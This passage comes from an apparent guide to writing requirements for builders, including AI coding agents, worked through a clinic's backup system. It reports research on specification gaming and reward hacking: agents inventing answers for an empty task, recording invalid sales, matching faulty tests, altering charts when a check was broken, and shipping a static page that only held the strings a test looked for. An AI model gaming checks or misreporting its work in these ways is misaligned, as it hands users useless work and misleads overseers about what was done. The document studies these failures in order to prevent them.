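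If the user forbids explosions, the user's mother falls from a window and breaks her neck instead. Each added condition rules out one outcome, and the pump produces another that still satisfies the wording. The pump also has a regret button, and it makes any future in which the user presses the button extremely unlikely. The button fails as a safeguard in the story because a burning beam flattens the user before he or she can reach it.

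Yudkowsky attributes the omission to how people make plans. A human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building, so "get my mother out" sounds much safer than it is. People reject a bad plan by picturing its consequences, not by checking a list of forbidden methods, and they picture only plans that resemble what they would do themselves. To judge every possible path, the pump would have to be given everything the user cares about, including the mother's health, her peace of mind and the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality. His conclusion applies to a device that can bring about any outcome physics allows. A backup contractor has far fewer options, so an author can exclude most of the bad ones, but authors overlook bad options for the same reason.

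In Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The design works as requested, and the user shares the plans online. The user never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing in the request prompted it to mention this, and the plans can't be taken back now that they are public.

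One commenter objected that nothing is ever perfectly safe, and another that the story is about the misuse of dangerous technology, not a flaw in the AI. Wentworth replied to the first by describing an aircraft whose flap and landing-gear levers were identical and next to each other. Pilots kept pulling the wrong one until somebody put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. Designers who deal with a danger have to get it right once, whereas if they leave it to users, every user has to get it right every time. The first commenter answered that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people have learned how accidents happen.

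Both points favour asking the question routinely, so that it does not depend on the author thinking of it at the time. A specification's author can ask every builder what else the delivery would make possible, and what is missing that an expert would have asked for. Wentworth's imagined model could have answered a general question like this. Asking would not catch everything because, as Berry (1997) remarks of contracts, it is hard to provide for situations that nobody has anticipated.

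### Understanding a wish and acting on it

In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky explained that his story of the Outcome Pump is about how much information it takes to describe human values. This matters for the goals an AI must be given, not for what it can understand or predict, and the pump itself is not an AI. Many readers had taken the story as a prediction that AI systems would fail to grasp what people mean, which today's language models seem to refute. A model asked how to get someone out of a burning building will suggest the fire brigade, not explosives. Some critics answer Yudkowsky that current models also do what their users mean. That is largely true for everyday requests, and it makes a good AI builder much safer than the pump.

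Even so, an AI builder may understand a written wish and still settle for something else. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe an agent that was told to repair partly converted records by fixing the failed fields with new data while "preserving" the fields that had already converted. The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which was correct. It then switched to merging all the data so that it could keep certain error messages, which the task had never mentioned. It noted that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and the finished code failed two of 69 tests. Some agents also ignore explicit instructions outright.

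Wang and Zhang build on Zave and Jackson's relation. In their account, the agent's choice satisfies the requirement only under premises that the agent has added to the task description. The agent may reinterpret the requirement, decide that a weaker version is good enough, see a conflict with another requirement, or conclude that some situations the original requirement covers will never arise. In the last case, the agent has adopted a domain assumption that the requirement's author never sees.

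Understanding R also does not provide K. A model may have learned exactly why clinics want backups without being told that this clinic's appointment program gets an update every spring, or that the receptionists share a password. A conscientious human contractor would also need to be told these facts.

### Four questions for each requirement

Requirements engineers call the reasoning from S and K to R a satisfaction argument. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, discusses it along with the questioning of requirements and assumptions. Authors don't need formal logic to use it. They can write down the goal first, in words that do not mention the machine, and then answer four questions about each requirement:

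- Why is it there?
- What has to be true of the world for it to serve that purpose?
- How could that turn out to be false?
- Who would know?

For the clinic, the answers might look like this:

| Requirement | Reason | Assumption | How it could be false | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system writes a backup file every night | The clinic should lose at most one day of bookings | The file contains all the bookings, the appointment program can load it, and it survives the loss of the originals | An update blocks access to the bookings; the file is on the disk that fails | The appointment program's vendor, for updates; the builder, for where the file is |
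| The job ends by 6 a.m. | Copying should not slow down reception | A job that has ended has copied everything, and nobody needs the system before 6 | The job breaks off early or finds nothing to copy; patients book online at night | The builder, for what happens when the job breaks off; the receptionists, for when people book |
| A status page shows green | Somebody should notice a failed backup in time to repair it | Green means that staff could restore the bookings, and somebody looks at the page | The light only checks the date on a file; the person who looks is on holiday | The builder, for what turns the light green; the manager, for who looks |

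The last column matters most to an author from outside the field, because it identifies whom to ask about each worry. The vendor can say in one email whether updates ever reset permissions. If they do, the manager can have the vendor announce each update, or require the backup to detect the change and raise an alarm. If nobody would know whether an assumption holds, the manager has to accept the risk or design around it.

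Comparing the "Reason" column with the goal also shows that no row serves the four-hour target or confidentiality. The three requirements alone would not have revealed these omissions, because each is sensible.

An AI builder can help fill in the table, because it brings its own assumptions. Just before their agents started writing code, Wang and Zhang asked them to report where they had decided to depart from a requirement's wording, and why. The agents then checked each decision against the task description. With one model, GPT-5.6-Luna, the average success rate over four runs of 113 tasks rose from 44.25% to 50.22%.

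The way they asked made a difference. They cast the agent as an adviser to people who might revise the task description, so it could report a decision without having to call the decision a mistake. The agent solved 49.6% of the tasks when given this role and 43.4% when asked without it, the same as with no intervention. These figures come from single runs and differ by only seven tasks, so they are weak evidence about the best wording. But asking takes an author little effort. Before work starts, the manager could ask the builder which sentences in the specification it would change and why.

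### The clinic's requirements as outcomes

With the reasons in view, the manager can replace the three requirements with statements about the clinic:

- After any loss of the clinic's own computers, staff can bring back every booking that was in the calendar 24 hours before the loss.
- The backup never noticeably slows the appointment program while reception is using it.
- If staff could not restore the latest backup, a named person hears about it before the clinic opens.

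The comparison with the goal adds two more:

- Staff can work with the restored calendar within four hours of the loss.
- Only people on the manager's list can read a backup.

Rewriting a requirement can reveal faults in its original wording. Suppose the nightly job copies the calendar as it stands at midnight and takes until five. If the disk fails at four, the newest complete copy shows the calendar as it was 28 hours earlier, so the clinic loses more than a day of bookings even though the job has never missed a night. The manager can now decide whether that loss is acceptable or the builder should make copies more often.

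Outcome requirements still depend on assumptions. Restoring within four hours is possible only if the clinic can get a spare computer, and the warning is useful only if the named person reads messages before work. The manager can examine these assumptions more easily than the old ones because they concern the clinic's own routine.

Outcomes are harder to check, however. Anyone can see in a few seconds whether a folder contains a file with last night's date. To find out whether staff can restore the bookings within four hours, the clinic has to set up a spare computer, rehearse for part of a day and repeat the rehearsal after changes. Even then, a real breakdown could go differently from the rehearsal. The manager also still needs the outside reviewer for the requirement about who can read the backups.

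Requirements stated as outcomes also leave the builder more freedom. This can help, because a competent builder may know a better method than a nightly file, such as copying each booking as soon as staff enter it. But "further from the centre of the building" was also an outcome, and the Outcome Pump achieved it with an explosion. The safety of each outcome depends on the other outcomes that limit how the builder may achieve it. A builder who had only the four-hour target, for example, could speed up the restore by leaving the files unencrypted.

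Jackson's definition of a specification explains another drawback of asking for outcomes. A specification should tell the builder enough to build the machine without further knowledge of the environment. An author who asks for outcomes leaves the builder to work out the specification, which requires knowing how the clinic runs. The manager should therefore hand over the table of assumptions with the outcomes. The old requirement for a nightly file can stay if the design still produces one, because a missing file is a quick and certain sign of trouble, even though the presence of a file proves very little.

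## Looking for the cheapest delivery that would pass

The manager's five outcomes leave the builder free to choose a method, and some methods would satisfy the wording without protecting the bookings. The manager can look for those methods before handing over the specification by asking how little a builder could do and still meet the wording.

### Deliveries that pass and deliveries that work

Imagine every delivery that any builder could hand over. Let P be the set of deliveries that would pass the acceptance checks, and W the set that would work, meaning that they would achieve the goal for as long as the author relies on them. The author wants something in W but can only insist on something in P. For the manager's three original requirements (a nightly file, an end by 6 a.m. and a green light), the two sets divide the possible deliveries like this:

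| | Works (in W) | Does not work (outside W) |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes (in P)** | A nightly copy that staff can restore | A nightly file with column headings and no bookings |
| **Fails (outside P)** | A system that copies each booking as staff enter it and never writes a nightly file | No backup at all |

Gaming is possible when P contains a delivery outside W. This is true of almost every real specification, so the author learns little from it. Gaming becomes likely when the delivery in P that takes the least effort lies outside W, or when the builder's search reaches one outside W first. For a contractor, effort means hours and money. For a coding agent that tries many candidates and keeps the best, it is roughly the number of attempts needed to reach the delivery.

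An author therefore doesn't have to exclude every sham. It is enough if every sham costs more than honest work:

lowest cost in P but outside W > lowest cost in both P and W

Suppose a contractor needs 20 hours to build a real backup, and one hour to write a script that creates an empty file with the right date. If the manager picks five bookings on the day and asks to see them restored, the contractor could still cheat, but only by having every booking ready somewhere, which is most of the work of a backup.

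Adding a requirement can only remove deliveries from P, and some of those it removes may be good. For example, requiring a nightly file rules out the continuous copying in the table. If the checks rule out everything in W, only shams can pass, and an honest builder has to report that the job can't be done as written.

A delivery can also leave W without leaving P, as the clinic's backup did after the update.

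### Why effort moves to what the checks measure

A builder can end up outside W without looking for loopholes. Suppose the contractor has ten hours left and could spend them on making the backup faster, which the checks measure, or on making it survive updates, which they don't. If payment depends on the checks, only the hours spent on speed can earn anything. A bonus for speed makes this worse, because it raises the return on speed and leaves the return on surviving updates at zero.

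*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model of this problem in employment. The model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers who respond strongly to incentive pay. A strong reward for the measured task would draw effort away from unmeasured tasks, so an employer who needs both done may do better with a weak reward.

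This holds only when the tasks compete for the same effort. If the contractor has to study the appointment program to make the backup fast, and what they learn also helps with updates, a bonus for speed may improve both. Instructing an AI agent to maximise one number can have a similar effect to offering a bonus.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an imperfect measure leaves no room for gaming at all. They consider an agent that learns from rewards. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. J₁(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average under the true reward function, which captures what the designer wants, and J₂(π) is what it earns under the proxy used in training. The two reward functions are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

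J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy then prefers π although π′ is really better, so a change that improves the score can make the result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because a set of rooms with a higher score is never worth less to the owner than a set with a lower score. Small changes in the owner's preferences can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that gives 1 point for each room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than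 cleaning the kitchen alone but is worth only 2.5.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that includes some policy along with all slight variations in its action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. In any other case, some small shift in those frequencies raises one reward function's sum and lowers the other's. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because that set also has room for small variations.

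For a finite list of policies, a second theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The proxy an author has written may still be hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one straight line. The 2026 paper also studies agents that plan with a false picture of their environment, which resembles the model gap. In this setting, large sets of policies are just as vulnerable, and the guarantee for finite lists no longer holds.

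We can infer little from these theorems about how often real projects go wrong. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. The definition of hackability that Skalse and colleagues use also includes harmless cases. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in theory solve climate change and score badly for it, but no training run would find that policy.

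*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024). The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it leads to a worse result than the reference policy does. The clinic's reference policy might be the receptionists' habit of printing the next day's appointments. The empty backup would then make things worse if they trusted it and stopped printing.

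The strict definition is too lenient for an author in one respect, because it ignores ties. A robot with the "unhackable" proxy for the attic and bedroom can leave the kitchen dirty and still get full marks. Pass/fail checks give everything in P the same result, so they produce ties everywhere. Such a check is hackable only if some useless delivery passes and some working delivery fails. If every working backup passed, the check would count as unhackable even if an empty file also passed, and a builder who wanted to save effort would choose the empty file.

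### A page with three strings

An obedient builder can also deliver something useless if the test checks for the wrong thing. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool that examines an existing web application, writes a specification and tests from it, and hands them to a coding agent that never sees the original. In one trial, the original was a small to-do list app that Fawcett had not written. The tool had recorded the text on the page without trying any of the app's functions, so the only visible test checked that three fixed strings appeared. The agent built a static page containing those strings, which passed the test but could not be used to manage a to-do list. In the same run, the agent also built a full set of server functions for reading, adding, changing and deleting tasks, which the test did not require, so it wasn't simply doing as little as possible.

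In another case, a timing error in the test made it type into a page before the page's software was ready to receive input, so the text was lost. The agent bypassed that software and wrote its own code to catch the early typing. The problem came from the speed of the test, and real users did not have it. On another page, a number counted up when the page loaded. The tool happened to take its screenshot when the number read "104+", and the agent replaced the counter with "104+" as permanent text.

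A test can also be too loose. One rebuilt server accepted a request that lacked a required field and saved an incomplete record, while the original would have refused the request. The test checked only that the server did not report an internal error, so either response would have passed.

These are single cases, and Fawcett both built the tool and did nearly all the checking. Fawcett has since corrected several other claims in the report, but not these. The cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. They also give whoever writes the requirements a reason to read each test as if it were the whole specification, since the builder may do the same.

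### How often AI builders find such deliveries

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured how often AI models take such opportunities. It used eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its developers or users would not want. In one, the model had to answer several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty, and the model knew that the check would only look for an answer in the right format. Making up an answer that passed, without mentioning the empty file, counted as gaming. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Two more settings used programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong result.

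Every leading model the researchers tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. They also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. The trained versions gamed 32% to 170% more often. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. These are relative increases, so a rise of 100% could mean going from 5% to 10%. More reasoning effort also raised the rates slightly, though not consistently across settings.

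The results show that an author shouldn't count on the builder to overlook an easy way to fake the work. They don't show how often builders game ordinary specifications, because the researchers designed the settings to make the exploits easy to carry out, and newer models have since replaced those in the study.

### Shortcuts, misunderstandings and inability

A useless delivery can result from a deliberate shortcut, a misunderstanding or the limits of the builder's ability, and the remedies differ. The cause is hard to tell from the result alone, and even an AI model's written reasoning may not reveal it, but researchers can change one fact and see whether the behaviour changes.

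Researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to cut the time a dashboard took to draw its charts from about 250 milliseconds to under 150, without changing how the charts looked. The automatic test for speed and appearance was broken, and the model could find this out. In two of 77 runs, it knowingly met the limit by altering the charts and submitted the work as finished. When the researchers restarted one of these runs just before that decision and told the model that the test was working again, the shortcut disappeared. Telling it that the repair was still pending made little difference, so the shortcut seems to have depended on the test being unavailable. A check that would catch a deliberate shortcut like this one helps, but it can deter the builder only if the builder knows about it.

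In another run of the same task, the speed measurements varied because the computer was busy. The model concluded that the charts would be fast enough on a quieter machine and submitted them. Telling it that the test was back did not stop it here. It submitted in 55 of 57 restarts with the message, compared with 73 of 96 without it, and its reasoning suggested that it was leaving the decision to the test. A working test would still catch the slow charts, but to stop the model from submitting them, the author would do better to provide a reliable speed measurement, because the noise gave the model a reason to dismiss the slow results.

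When a model misunderstands an instruction, the instruction needs to be clearer. Fawcett gave several models an instruction about building one test at a time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built one part of the application and stopped, because it took the instruction to forbid further work while any test was failing. In a later randomised comparison, it stalled in all five runs with the original wording, all five with a rewording that kept the same meaning, and none of the five with a clarified version. More checks would not have helped, since the model was already trying to obey.

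Sometimes the builder can't do the work. Fawcett gave a weaker model an application that failed because of a fault in the server's settings. In three runs, the model rewrote parts of the application or its configuration, which could not fix the fault. It also said that the cause probably lay outside the application, and it honestly reported the failing tests. An author who gets such a report should find a more capable builder or supply the missing information, because a builder that can't meet the current requirements would also fail stricter ones.

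A builder that can't do the job as specified needs an acceptable way to say so. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models in the empty-file setting to skip any task they could not solve, the gaming rate fell to 7% for Grok 4 and to below 3% for every other model. A similar option helped less with the programming problems. But in the DeepSeek group's version of a programming task with a faulty test, letting the model ask the user a question cut the rate at which it wrote in the wrong answer from 12.2% to 0.4%. The clinic manager can get much of this benefit by adding a sentence to the specification saying that the builder should report any requirement it can't meet and that doing so won't count as failure.

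### An exercise before commissioning

The author can look for cheap shams with an exercise that requires only the draft specification and an hour or two:

1. Assume that the delivery passed every check and later failed in use. Write down how it happened, in as many different ways as possible. For each, explain why the checks passed.
2. For each requirement, describe the laziest delivery that would satisfy its wording. Then describe the laziest one that would satisfy all the requirements together.
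3. Add or change a requirement to exclude each useless delivery, or to make it more expensive than the real thing. Check that the change doesn't exclude good deliveries, and that somebody can judge whether the builder has met it.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with the new version, until the cheapest delivery the author can describe is one they would be glad to have.

In the first step, the author imagines that a failure has already happened and explains it, instead of asking whether one is likely. Planners call this a premortem. Advocates often cite an experiment by the psychologists Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) on how people explain events they imagine as having already happened. The experiment did not involve specifications, so it can't show how many gaps an author will find this way. A better argument for the exercise is that it takes an afternoon and lets the author look for cheap deliveries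 in P but outside W before the builder does.

More direct evidence supports showing the resulting list to an AI builder. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly told their models not to use the particular exploit that each setting offered, which reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Rates fell almost to zero in the sales setting and by less in the programming settings. The researchers expect a smaller effect in practice, because they knew the exploit in advance and people writing requirements usually don't. A warning doesn't check the delivery, so each item on the list should also lead to a change in a requirement.

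### Two rounds on the clinic's backup

The manager starts with failure stories. In one, a receptionist accidentally deletes a doctor's appointments on Monday, and nobody notices until Thursday. The builder's system keeps only the latest copy, which no longer contains the appointments. The system still meets the first outcome, which covers only the loss of the clinic's computers. The manager therefore adds a requirement that staff be able to look up the calendar as it stood on any of the last 30 days.

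Next, the manager looks for the laziest delivery that would satisfy each outcome:

| Outcome | Laziest delivery | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can bring back every booking that was in the calendar 24 hours before the loss | A list that gains every new booking and never drops a cancelled one, so old cancellations reappear as appointments | The restored calendar contains exactly the appointments of 24 hours before, no more and no fewer |
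| The backup never noticeably slows the appointment program | No backup | None, since the first outcome excludes this |
| If staff could not restore the latest backup, a named person hears about it before the clinic opens | A message every morning that the backup may have failed | The system restores the latest backup as a test every night and sends a warning only if the test fails |
| Staff can work with the restored calendar within four hours | A picture of the calendar that staff can read but not edit | Staff can add, move and cancel appointments in the restored calendar |
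| Only people on the manager's list can read a backup | An encrypted file whose key nobody has kept | None, since the first outcome excludes this |

In the second round, which tests the new wording, the first change turns out to be too strict. A system that restores the calendar as it stood five minutes before the loss would fail the requirement, although it is better than the one the manager had in mind. The manager now asks for the calendar as it stood at some moment in the last 24 hours.

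The new warning has a worse fault. The easiest nightly test to build would compare the number of appointments in the restored copy with the number that the job had copied. After an update that blocked access to the bookings, both numbers would be zero, the test would pass and nobody would get a warning, so the original disaster could happen again. The manager therefore requires the test to compare the restored copy with the list of the next day's appointments that the receptionists see on their screens. If the warning system itself broke down, staff would hear nothing and assume that the test had passed. So the manager asks for a short message every morning, whatever the result, and tells the named person to treat a missing message as a failure.

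The last problem the manager finds is with the four-hour restore. The easiest way to protect the files is to keep the key on the clinic's main computer. A trial on a spare computer would then succeed as long as the main one was still running, but a real restore would fail because the key would have been lost with the main computer's disk. The manager changes the trial so that someone switches off the main computer first, and a receptionist then restores the files on a machine the builder has not prepared, following instructions kept outside the clinic.

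After two rounds, the manager can no longer think of a way to pass that takes much less work than making a real backup. This may only mean the manager has run out of ideas. Each round rules out a failure that somebody imagined, just as the user of the Outcome Pump ruled out explosions and then had to think of windows. The exercise works best when the author knows the subject. The manager noticed the returning cancellations because receptionists deal with cancellations every day.

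The lost key was the only confidentiality problem the manager found, and one of the changes has created another. The nightly test leaves a readable copy of the appointments on a computer each morning unless the system deletes it. A manager who knows little about storage may never ask where that copy goes, so someone who understands storage should also read the specification.

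## Having others question and formalise the specification

A storage expert who reads the clinic's specification may notice the readable copy that the nightly test leaves behind, but cannot know whether the manager would accept losing a morning's bookings. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), the Microsoft researcher Lahiri explains that, more generally, people can test code against a specification, but only the user can say whether the specification is right. He uses "intent formalization" to mean turning what someone wants into statements a machine can check, and he considers validating those statements the main bottleneck.

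One of his examples is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. It could also drop every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 4. An AI model typically writes the first program. An author who can't read code won't find that choice in it, but can say at once which list is right. Other people and AI systems can turn a specification into questions the author can answer, though they can't replace the author's judgement.

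### Examples to approve or reject

TiCoder, a tool introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), asks such questions while a language model is writing code. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each consisting of an input and an expected output.
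3. The tool runs every test on every candidate and records which candidates pass.
4. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks whether the program should behave that way.
5. The user answers yes, no or "undefined". The last answer is for inputs the function isn't meant to handle, such as the square root of −4 in a program for ordinary numbers.
6. After a yes or no, the tool discards the candidates that contradict the answer. It then returns to step 4 until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests.

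The user ends up with a list of approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs. To choose the test in step 4, the tool counts the candidates that pass (G⁺) and those that fail (G⁻):

score = min(G⁺, G⁻) / max(G⁺, G⁻)

With ten candidates, a test that five of them pass scores 1, and either answer removes five. A test that nine pass scores only 1/9, because a yes would remove a single candidate. A test that all ten pass scores 0.

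In Lahiri's example, a user wants the elements that two lists share. The user accepts 2, 3 as the output for the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, but rejects 2, 2 for the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3. These two responses establish that the program should return each shared element only once, and the user didn't have to know that mathematicians call such a collection a set.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried this on 15 programmers from industry and universities. Each programmer did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. For every task, the researchers prepared five programs, one correct and four containing faults that a language model had made. The programmers had to find the correct one, or say that none of those shown was correct.

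| What the assistant did | Correct judgements | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| First asked the programmer to approve or reject two tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| First asked the programmer to supply the output for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% and both reductions in mental load were statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not.

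Judging a proposed answer seems to be easier than producing one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0 correctly accepted it. When the programmers had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues concede that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. They consider it essential that users can skip a question, because a mistake like this makes the tool discard every correct program.

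The study is only partly relevant to an author from outside the field. The participants knew Python and still had to choose among the remaining programs themselves. The researchers had also explained what each program should do, so the study did not test whether examples help people discover a requirement they had not thought of. The tests were chosen in advance to remove one or two of the faulty programs, and a tool can't guarantee that its tests will do this in ordinary use.

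A larger experiment replaced the user with a program that always answered correctly. GPT-4-turbo's top-ranked program was correct on 70% of 427 short Python problems before any questions were answered, 81% after one yes-or-no answer, and 83% after five. Real people would improve the results less because they make mistakes. But most of the improvement came from the first answer, so even an author with little time can benefit.

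### Questions that settle the ambiguities

Approving examples works best when the author can recognise a right result on sight. Other gaps concern facts and decisions, such as which parts of an existing system the builder may change, and somebody has to ask about them. *OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that build and modify operating systems. One agent reads the developer's request together with the existing code, looks for missing or conflicting information, and "grills" the developer about what it finds. After each answer, the agent looks at the code again, which may raise further questions, and it continues until it and the developer share one interpretation.

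The agent records the outcome in a plan and a specification. The plan contains the goals, the parts of the system that the builder may change, the conditions for calling the work finished, and "non-goals", such as existing behaviour that must not change. The non-goals helped in a repair to Linux, where an error message pointed to the wrong place in the user's input. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, corrected the position but also changed the type of error. OSFoundry's plan listed the error type as a non-goal, and its agent corrected only the position. An author can ask any builder for a list of non-goals before work starts.

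Zhang and colleagues compared OSFoundry with Codex on 11 repairs to Linux, using the same language model for both. OSFoundry succeeded in nine and Codex in five. This does not show that questioning helps, because the researchers switched it off for the comparison. The agent wrote its plan and specification in one pass from a task description, without any answers from a human.

Questioning can also miss requirements that the agent doesn't suspect. In one of the two repairs that both systems failed, a name in a file record had to begin directly after the record's header. OSFoundry required only that it begin somewhere inside the record. A developer who knew the file format could have supplied the stricter rule, but the agent would have had to suspect that the rule existed before it could ask.

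Zhang and colleagues designed the questioning for people who develop operating systems. An author from another field may guess the answer to a question such as "Which encryption standard do you want?", and the guess then goes into the specification as if it were a decision. It is better to ask the system to rephrase each technical question as a choice between consequences. The clinic manager who can't choose an encryption standard can still decide whether a technician at the storage company may ever read patients' names. Any question the system can't rephrase this way should probably go to an outside expert.

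### The same text for two builders

Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, suggests a way to find ambiguities without first asking questions. Claude Code built a coding agent from his 926-word specification, and that agent then built another from the same text. For anyone who relies on a specification in this way, he recommends having two engineers or two AI models implement it independently and comparing the observable behaviour of the results. Wherever the behaviour differs, the specification is ambiguous.

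An author who can't read code can make this comparison, because it only involves how the programs behave. The manager could have two systems build a small trial version of the backup, delete the same appointments from each, and compare the restored calendars. Each difference gives the manager an example to approve or reject. Monperrus borrows the principle from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently. He offers this as a rule of thumb and did not test how many ambiguities it finds.

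Agreement between the builders is much weaker evidence than a difference. Suppose nine out of ten builders take "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number, but the author wants to drop repeated numbers altogether. If two builders choose their readings independently, the probability that they agree is

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

If two independent builders each have a 0.9 probability of choosing the same wrong reading, both choose it with probability 0.81. When the author sees two matching programs, both are therefore almost certainly wrong. With ten independent builders, the probability that all of them are wrong is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the author would have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one difference.

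AI models with similar training are unlikely to be that independent, and if they all read the sentence the same way, even a hundred of them will agree. TiCoder has this weakness too. Its tests can separate candidates only if some candidate follows the author's intended reading. If none does, the test that would reveal the misunderstanding scores 0 and goes to the bottom of the list.

### What a proof guarantees

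Some engineers remove ambiguity by writing the specification in a mathematical language. In such a formal specification, a precise rule determines whether any given output is acceptable for any given input. The rule usually has two parts. A precondition describes the inputs the program must handle, for example "the list is sorted". A postcondition describes the right outputs for those inputs, for example "the result is the first position at which the number occurs, or −1 if it does not occur". If p(x) is what program p returns for input x, the program satisfies the specification when

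for every valid input x, the pair (x, p(x)) is acceptable.

Testing checks this for as many inputs as somebody has time to try. A program called a verifier tries to prove it for all inputs by working through the code's logic instead of running it.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. A specification that is too weak accepts wrong results, so the verifier may certify a useless program, while one that is too strong rejects right results, so a good program may fail. "Too weak" and "too strong" are safer than the technical terms, which researchers use inconsistently. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it doesn't reject correct behaviour, while *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls it "sound" if it doesn't accept incorrect behaviour.

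Lahiri gives an example of a weak specification that looked convincing. The program was supposed to return the elements that two lists, a and b, have in common. GPT-4 wrote a formal specification with two conditions:

- if x is in the result, then x is in both a and b;
- no element appears in the result more than once.

Expert reviewers had rated this specification "strong". Yet the first condition restricts only the elements that are in the result, and an empty list has none, so it can't violate either condition. A program that always returns an empty list would therefore pass the verifier for every possible pair of lists. The repair is to require that x is in the result *if and only if* it is in both a and b. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the two versions accept different results:

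| Result | Accepted with "if" | Accepted with "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| Empty list | Yes | No |
| 2, 5 | No | No |

An automatic check exposed the fault without needing a program to test. It alters a correct result and checks whether the specification rejects the altered version. Across the whole evaluation, it found three specifications the reviewers had mislabelled and two with inconsistencies from copying errors.

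An author can do the same by hand with a specification in ordinary language. The manager could take a perfectly restored calendar and spoil it in one way at a time, by removing an appointment, adding a cancelled one or swapping two patients. For each spoiled calendar, some sentence in the specification should exclude it. Adding a cancelled appointment would have exposed the loophole that the manager closed earlier, which allowed extra items, whereas GPT-4's mistake allowed missing ones.

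### How well AI systems write formal specifications

An author who can't write a formal specification might ask an AI system to write one. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The AI agents had to translate each problem from ordinary language into a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, but did not have to write the programs.

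To judge the answers, the researchers turned each specification into a small program that could accept or reject concrete cases. They then ran it on four kinds of case:

- valid inputs, which it should accept (80 per problem on average);
- invalid inputs, which it should reject (21);
- correct outputs, which it should accept (78);
- wrong outputs, which it should reject (55).

Many of these cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants write to break each other's solutions after the solutions have passed the official tests. A specification counted as correct only if it handled every case properly. The agents could try their drafts on three sample cases, all of which a correct specification should accept.

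Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three openly available models solved between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications contained Verus language errors. Specifications with faults in meaning typically left out a condition on the inputs, accepted wrong outputs, such as a rectangle that was not the best one, or rejected right outputs because a condition was needlessly complicated.

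GPT-5.3-Codex scored 57.8%, but it would have scored 76.6% if the researchers had tested its specifications only on the cases a specification should accept. About a quarter of its specifications that accepted every correct case also accepted at least one incorrect case. An author who tests a specification only on good results will never find this fault.

A builder that can do a job may still be unable to specify it. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex produced a working Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. It was also an unreliable reviewer. When asked to judge 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 (26%).

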